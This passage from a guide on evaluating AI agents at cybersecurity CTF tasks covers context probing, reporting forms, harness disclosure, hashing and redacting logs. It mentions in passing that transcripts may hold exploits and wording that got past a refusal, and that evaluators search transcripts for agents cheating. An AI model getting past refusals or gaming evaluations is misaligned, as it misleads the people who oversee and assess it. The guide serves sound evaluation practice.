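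Comparisons within each agent keep the main model fixed. AgentDiet, one of the token-saving methods, compresses the history with a cheaper model. It reduced the Cybench agent's total cost from $49.34 to $28.10 but raised OpenCode's from $8.58 to $11.26. Codex's total cost fell by about a quarter, but rose by 10% on the seven tasks it solved both with and without AgentDiet. The Cybench agent and EnIGMA each solved one task fewer with AgentDiet, which could easily be chance.

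The researchers found only two cases in which an agent demonstrably lost information to compression and then retrieved it. Both were OpenCode runs with AgentDiet, and both succeeded, though the loss meant extra effort. Two is probably an undercount for the 160 runs with token-saving methods, because the researchers required evidence of the text before and after compression as well as the later retrieval. They also didn't count such cases in the runs without additions, where the Cybench agent and EnIGMA were already truncating their history.

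Across all 200 runs of both models, finding and understanding code took 43.1% of tokens, and reasoning about the flaw took another 17.3%. These shares include the re-sent history. The split between the two activities is uncertain because a review of the labels moved about 12 percentage points from the first to the second, but their combined share stayed at about 60%. Most tokens therefore went to reading and interpreting code, which an agent may have to repeat after losing its context.

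Lu and colleagues also built a tool that stores such findings outside the conversation. On 20 other tasks, it reduced Codex's total cost by 18.0% and OpenCode's by 23.7% without lowering either agent's success rate. The figures cover one selected run per task, and the tool also changes how agents search code, so it's unclear how much the stored findings helped.

### Probing an undisclosed limit

When a product's limit is unknown, an evaluator can plant markers in a long text and ask for them back.

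1. Prepare filler text that resembles the real task, such as ordinary source code. Insert random strings at measured distances from the end, each with its own label. Sending the text once through the API of the same model gives the token count, if that model is available there.

2. Open a new conversation with memory, search and code execution switched off where possible. Paste the text instead of uploading it, and record whether the product rejects it or turns it into an attachment.

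3. Ask for the string belonging to each label. Include a label that doesn't appear in the text, to catch invented answers.

4. Narrow the interval. If the chat returns a marker 32,000 tokens back but not one 64,000 back, test 48,000 next. Starting from a range of 256,000 tokens, six halvings narrow it to 4,000.

5. Use new markers and a new conversation for every attempt. Repeat each distance several times and on different days, since a vendor can change the limit overnight, as OpenAI did with Codex.

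Five conversations at each of six distances on each of three days make 90 in total. ChatGPT's terms prohibit automatically extracting data, so someone may have to run them by hand.

The probe can overestimate or underestimate the context window. A product that searches earlier text can retrieve a marker from far outside the window, which makes the window look larger than it is. A model can also overlook a marker that is in its context, which makes the window look smaller. A summary may keep a conspicuous random string but drop the code around it, or keep the gist of the code but drop the string. If the product switches to another model during the test, the results may combine two limits. In ChatGPT Business, even the Instant setting can add reasoning automatically, which may change how much room is left for input.

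Running the same text through the API helps to check whether poor recall explains a missed marker. If the model finds the marker there but repeatedly misses it in the chat, the chat's handling of the text is the more likely cause. Finding the marker is still only weak evidence that the model can use code at that distance. An evaluator can test this more directly by planting two related facts far apart, such as a length check and a buffer's size, and asking a question that requires both.

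Suppose the chat returns 15 of 15 markers at 40,000 tokens, nine of 15 at 48,000 and none of 15 at 56,000 over three days. Even the perfect score is compatible with a true recall rate as low as about 80%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The evaluator can report these counts as observed recall, together with the dates, plan, selected model and settings, but cannot conclude that the context window is 48,000 tokens. A 54,000-token window partly filled by instructions could produce this pattern, as could a 200,000-token window in a product that trims old messages early.

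## Writing up results when the model or context length is not disclosed

If a write-up puts counts from a marker probe and context limits from a vendor's pricing page in one column headed "context length", readers can't tell which figures the evaluator observed and which the vendor stated. A blank cell is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the vendor publishes no figure or that the evaluator forgot to record it.

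### Four kinds of entry

Each entry in a write-up should carry one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies | What to add | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented by the vendor | An official page or file gives the value | Title of the page and the date of reading | OpenAI's pricing page listed 27,000 tokens for free users of the Instant model in June 2026 |
| Observed by the evaluator | A log, a screen or a test shows the value | The saved record or the test counts | The chat returned 15 of 15 markers at 40,000 tokens and none of 15 at 56,000 |
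| Not disclosed | The evaluator looked and found no value | Where and when they looked | No version number on the chat's screen or help page |
| Not recorded | The value was available, but nobody saved it | Whether anyone can still recover it | A CLI agent's version number that nobody copied before an update |

If the first two labels apply to the same field but their values differ, both values belong in the write-up. The Codex user who found GPT-5.2 in the log would have lost the evidence of the switch by keeping only one model name.

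"Not disclosed" means the vendor did not release the information, while "not recorded" means the evaluator failed to write it down and can avoid the omission next time. Using the same label for both blames vendors for evaluators' omissions and leaves readers unsure whether repeating the run would help.

Figures from third-party guides, such as those for Claude's web chat in the earlier table of context limits, fit none of the labels, but they can go in a note that names the guide. An evaluator can enter "no fallbacks" as an observation only if the product would have shown or logged a fallback and someone checked for one.

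### What happens when a guess fills a field

Suppose an evaluator cannot find a web chat's context limit and reports it as 200,000 tokens, the figure in the API documentation for the same model. One task asks the model to find a flaw in 150,000 tokens of source code, and the model fails. A reader would conclude that all the code fitted and that the model overlooked the flaw. But if the chat passed only 54,000 tokens to the model, the model may never have received the function that contains the flaw. If the evaluator had written "not disclosed", the reader would have known that the failure had at least two possible explanations.

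A form with several guessed entries is less reliable than it looks. If five entries are each 90% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Anyone who later copies the values into a review will probably leave out the evaluator's doubts.

Careful studies can also contain estimated or provisional figures. Zhang and colleagues list a context cap of 32,000 tokens in their example disclosure card but describe the same figure as an estimate in their detailed specification. Dhakal and colleagues enforced their spending cap for GPT-5.2 with software that used placeholder prices. They recalculated the costs at official prices from saved token counts and explained the correction, but nobody can determine which runs would have stopped at a different point under the right prices.

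An evaluator who has a reasonable estimate can give it in the discussion, together with the reasoning, and leave the field as "not disclosed".

### The reporting form

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, recommends a "pipeline card" for each scored task and a separate record of each run with the model's identity, serving details, timestamps and results. The same split works here because some facts are the same for every run and others change between attempts. The evaluator describes the tasks and the scoring once, then fills in the fields below for each product, with a separate entry for each attempt where a value can change.

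| Field | What to enter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Full product name, version number, operating system or browser | An update can change the scaffold and its defaults |
| Account tier | Plan, workspace settings, any identity check for security work | Tools, context limits and safety checks vary by account |
| Dates | Start and end of each attempt, with the time zone | Readers can match a run to a known change, such as the cut to Codex's window on 13 July 2026 |
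| Model as displayed | Exact name on the screen and the reasoning setting | This is what the operator selected |
| Model as logged | Identifier for each response, and which log or field it came from | It can reveal a switch that the displayed name does not |
| Context limit as documented | Figure, page, date of reading, and whether output counts towards it | Vendors' pages change and sometimes conflict |
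| Context as observed | Probe counts, compactions, rejected or converted files | The model may have received far less than the documented limit |
| Tools | Tools available, tools used, results of the test before the run | A missing tool and an ignored tool call for different explanations |
| Network | Whether commands could reach the target, and whether search covered live pages | Some tasks are impossible without a connection, and search can find published solutions |
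| Prompts | Exact wording, custom instructions, saved memories, and the system prompt if visible | Extra hints or old notes can change the score |
| Budgets | Limits set and amounts used, in every unit the product shows, and what ended each run | A run that hit its cap differs from one that gave up |
| Attempts | Definition of an attempt, number per task, every retry | Unreported retries turn a pass@1 into a pass@k |
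| Human help | Number of operators, relay script, each intervention, minutes of work | Readers can separate aided from unaided solves |
| Refusals | Tasks affected, follow-up messages, scoring rule | Counting refusals as failures or dropping them can change the result |
| Fallback | Setting, tasks affected, step of each switch, model that took over | Readers need the count to put bounds on the selected model's own score |
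| Exclusions | Number and list of tasks dropped or repaired, the reason, and when the evaluator decided | Dropping tasks after seeing the scores can create a difference |

The exclusions field needs a number because a prose description can be vague. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) audits problems that include "silent subsetting" (running part of a benchmark and reporting it as the whole), using different scaffolds under one benchmark name, and describing a grader without fixing its version. Cost was the worst-reported field in the audit. This matters for interface comparisons because two products can solve the same number of tasks at very different prices.

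ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation and industry department, recommends that evaluators explain the purpose of the test and disclose their relationship with the developer. Both items also belong at the top of the form. Knowing the purpose lets readers judge whether a missing network connection counts as a fault in the test or a property of the product.

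### Harness Cards and harness-model pairs

Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long agent tasks can't support model comparisons unless the researchers disclose the harness. They propose a Harness Card with seven layers. The last column below is an estimate of how much of each layer an outside evaluator could fill in for a web chat.

| Layer | Examples of required details | What an outsider can learn about a chat |
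|---|---|---|
| Execution | Sandbox, file and network access, time and step limits | File and network access, by testing |
| Tool | Tool list, format of descriptions and errors | Tools that appear in the conversation |
| Context | Cap, ordering, summarising, retrieval, memory | Documented limits and probe results |
| Scheduling | Loop, stopping rule, retries, delegation | When a reply ended, but not the rule behind it |
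| Observability | Logs, checkpoints, whether anyone can audit a failure | The conversation and visible tool output |
| Verification | Output checks, self-checks, test runs | Little, unless the checks appear on the screen |
| Governance | Permissions, blocked actions, human approvals | Account settings and visible approvals |

For an open-source scaffold, the researchers can complete the card from the code. For a web chat interface, they would have to write "not disclosed" in much of it, but those entries still show readers how many explanations for a result can't be ruled out. The card also lacks fields for account tier, dates, refusals and fallback. Researchers who control their own harness and call an API can omit some of these, but those comparing commercial products need them all.

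A short card can also leave out details that affect the score. Zhang and colleagues' compact example has seven rows, while the specification they consider necessary to reproduce their experiment has 25. Only the longer version records that the fullest harness rejected empty answers, while the simplest one accepted them.

For comparing models, they accept either one fixed harness or a grid. They discuss the objection that separating the model from the harness is artificial because people use them together. They agree for deployment, but reply that anyone who reads a score as a ranking of models needs to isolate the model's contribution. They leave open whether disclosure is enough to stop researchers from picking a harness that favours the model they prefer. Such picking would be easier to spot if researchers recorded every setting they tried and discarded, as the International Network for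 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends.

Zhang and colleagues also propose measures for explaining a score, though they haven't yet estimated them in their own experiment. One is context retention, the share of relevant files, tests and constraints present in the prompt at each step. It would be ideal for testing whether compaction caused a failure, but calculating it requires the text the model received. An outsider can't read that text in a web chat that hides the assembled prompt, or in Codex after its server has returned an encrypted summary.

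Vats and Golev propose comparing harness-model pairs. Alongside the pass rate, they would report tokens per solved task, a count of each type of failure, and the average number of turns per task in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command. A person supervising the agent has to wait through these turns and read them. OpenCode averaged about two per task and Goose 0.2 to 0.3.

Their own study shows where this is difficult. They reached the models through OpenRouter and left settings such as temperature at its defaults. They warn that those defaults, the route to the model and the model version can all change between runs. They also could not split Goose's tokens into input and output, because their evaluation software received only a total. If the model in a web chat is unknown, the evaluator can't even name the pair and can identify only the product, on a particular plan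 and date.

### Official guidance

NIST released the draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as preliminary, voluntary, and covering agent systems as well as language models. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

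According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty, qualify their claims and avoid generalising too far. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), an outside organisation's response, says the draft treats the scaffold as a test setting, along with an agent's budget and stopping conditions. If so, a score reported without its scaffold would be incomplete under the draft, much as Zhang and colleagues argue. The International Network's guidance of July 2026 still refers to the draft, so evaluators who cite NIST AI 800-2 should name the version.

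The International Network recommends that evaluators save the model version, the provider, the settings and the exact version of the evaluation code, and state whether the model's safeguards were on. It also recommends labelling each log as a debugging, development or final run. When evaluators compare a chat with a CLI agent, these labels prevent the common mistake of including in the results a practice attempt that happened to go well.

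The network also warns that commercial providers may offer different context lengths for the same model. It suggests checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This check can reveal a badly degraded service, but a matching score doesn't confirm which model was tested, since two models can get the same score.

All of this is work for evaluators, who can't report details that vendors withhold. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft for NIST dated July 2026, offers templates for documenting models and datasets publicly. NIST intends such drafts as proposals to standards bodies, which may change them. Evaluators can't count on vendors adopting templates that cover serving details and product limits, but if vendors did, fewer entries would be marked "not disclosed."

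### Results that nobody can repeat

One objection to a detailed form is that it is pointless for products that change without notice. By the time a reader tries to repeat the test, the vendor may have changed the instructions, shortened the context window or retired the model, so exact replication may be impossible however good the notes are.

The objection holds against an undated claim, such as "the CLI agent solves 60% of these tasks", but not against the claim that a named version solved 24 of 40 tasks in a particular week. Readers can check the second claim against the records. They can also run the same tasks on the current product and compare the scores. If the scores differ, either the product has changed or the difference is due to chance.

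An evaluator can protect records against undetected edits by publishing cryptographic hashes of the task files, prompts, scoring script and raw logs, while keeping the files themselves private. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. A reviewer who later receives the files can recalculate the hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the files since the hashes were published.

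If the evaluator publishes a hash of the task list and scoring rules before the first run, a reviewer can later check that neither was changed after the scores were seen, which a hash published with the results can't show. If a file is short and easy to guess, such as a one-line prompt, someone could work out its contents by testing likely versions against the hash. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and keeping the string so that the reviewer can check the hash.

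Dhakal and colleagues counted a run as solved only if its transcript contained a string whose hash matched that of the flag they had planted. This lets a scoring script check flags without containing them.

Evaluators can also alternate between the CLI and the chat interface task by task, which spreads the effect of any update during the test across both. If they instead finish all the CLI runs in one week and all the chat runs in the next, an update between the two will look like a difference between interfaces.

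### Logs that are unsafe to publish

Full transcripts of security tasks can contain working exploits, credentials and wording that got past a refusal. Publishing them could help attackers and put the solutions into later models' training data. But if only a score is published, readers can't check whether the model was given hints or found a published solution, or whether a different model ran the task.

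Under ISED's guidance, the public gets enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive material under controls, and developers may need full details of weaknesses to fix them. For datasets too dangerous to release, ISED recommends describing how the evaluator built and validated them, and sharing metadata and possibly invented examples. It thinks evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of the test set to limit contamination.

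The release by Dhakal and colleagues is a good model for what to make public. It includes the exact prompts, agent configurations, benchmark repairs, analysis scripts and a table of 1,456 attempts, covering 104 puzzles in 14 passes, from which readers can recalculate every solve rate. The researchers withheld the full logs to avoid distributing a collection of exploits, but published two transcripts with the flags removed. Two transcripts are too few for outsiders to study why attempts failed, though the researchers write in their own checklist that readers should be able to do so. Giving reviewers access to the remaining logs would let them study the failures without making the exploits public.

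A redacted log can keep a great deal:

- Timestamps, model identifiers, token counts and the name of each tool.

- Whether each command succeeded, and what ended the run.

- Refusals, fallback notices and the type of every human intervention.

The evaluator can replace the removed text with a label such as "exploit script, 46 lines", so readers know something was removed. The redacted file has its own hash, and a reviewer with both versions can confirm that the redactions removed only what the labels describe.

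Reviewers should choose which logs to read, because an evaluator might pick the cleanest. Suppose a comparison has 80 attempts, and four of them contain a hint that the evaluator failed to report. A random sample of 20 logs would miss all four with probability

(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / (80 × 79 × 78 × 77) ≈ 0.31

Reading 40 logs reduces this to about 6%. The running example has only 38 solved attempts (24 and 14), so it makes more sense to read all of them and sample the failures. A hint or published solution in a solved attempt would inflate the score. For larger sets, CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes using AI tools to search transcripts for cheating. These tools need the full text, so evaluators should keep the original logs even if they never publish them.

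### Rewriting one sentence

An evaluator might write about the invented comparison, "Model X solved 60% in the terminal and 35% in chat, so agents are better hackers."

Using "Model X" for both products implies, without evidence, that the same model answered in both. "The terminal" and "chat" could mean any of dozens of products and versions. The sentence gives percentages but omits the number of tasks and any dates. Its conclusion overgeneralizes from two products to all agents, and from CTF puzzles to all hacking.

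With products and dates supplied for illustration, and the earlier invented details filled in, the evaluator could write this instead:

> Between 28 September and 2 October 2026, Claude Code 2.1.283 solved 24 of 40 new CTF tasks, and Claude's web chat on a Pro plan solved 14. Each product had one attempt of up to an hour per task. The difference was 25 percentage points (95% interval: 8 to 42). Fifteen tasks needed a live server that the chat could not reach, and Claude Code solved eight of them. Operators suggested a new approach in two of Claude Code's solves and five of the chat's. We selected Claude Opus 5.5 in both products. Claude Code's logs record that model for every response, but we did not save the model labels in the chat.

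This is longer and less quotable, but a buyer can use it. It also attributes the missing information about the chat's model to the evaluator, since Claude's apps label responses after a fallback.

### Which claims survive

In the next table, "unknown" means the field is marked "not disclosed" or "not recorded" for at least one product. The claims assume the test is otherwise sound.

| Claim | Model unknown | Context limit unknown | Both unknown |
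|---|---|---|---|
| Product A solved more of these tasks than product B on these dates | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Product B could not reach the servers that some tasks required | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| In a randomised trial, people did better with product A than with product B | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Model M can solve this task | Falls | Stands if M solved it unaided | Falls |
| Changing the interface changed model M's score | Falls | Stands for the interface as a whole | Falls |
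| Model M is better than model N | Falls | Falls as a general ranking | Falls |
| A larger context window caused the higher score | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Comparisons between products are still valid when the model or context length is undisclosed, because customers use the whole product, including the parts they can't see. If a vendor serves a weaker model or trims the conversation without disclosing it, the effect is part of the product's performance that week. The results don't extend to later versions or other plans.

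When the model is known but its context limit is not, evaluators can still report unaided solves and the effect of the interface as a whole. But if model M ran with more usable context than model N, M's higher score doesn't show that M is the better model. A ranking of models within one product applies only to the models as that product serves them.

Knowing both context limits does not help support the last claim if the models are unknown, because a different model could have produced the higher score. The compaction-trigger test can still show an effect within the CLI agent if the logs confirm that the model stayed the same.

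If the logs identify the model for only 34 of 40 tasks, the evaluator can report those results and put bounds on the model's score over all 40, as with fallback. In the rewritten example, the evaluator can still claim that Opus 5.5 solved 22 tasks unaided in Claude Code, but can't attribute the gap between the products to the interface. If the old chat conversations still show their model labels, the team can change "not recorded" to "observed" and reconsider whether the interface explains the gap.
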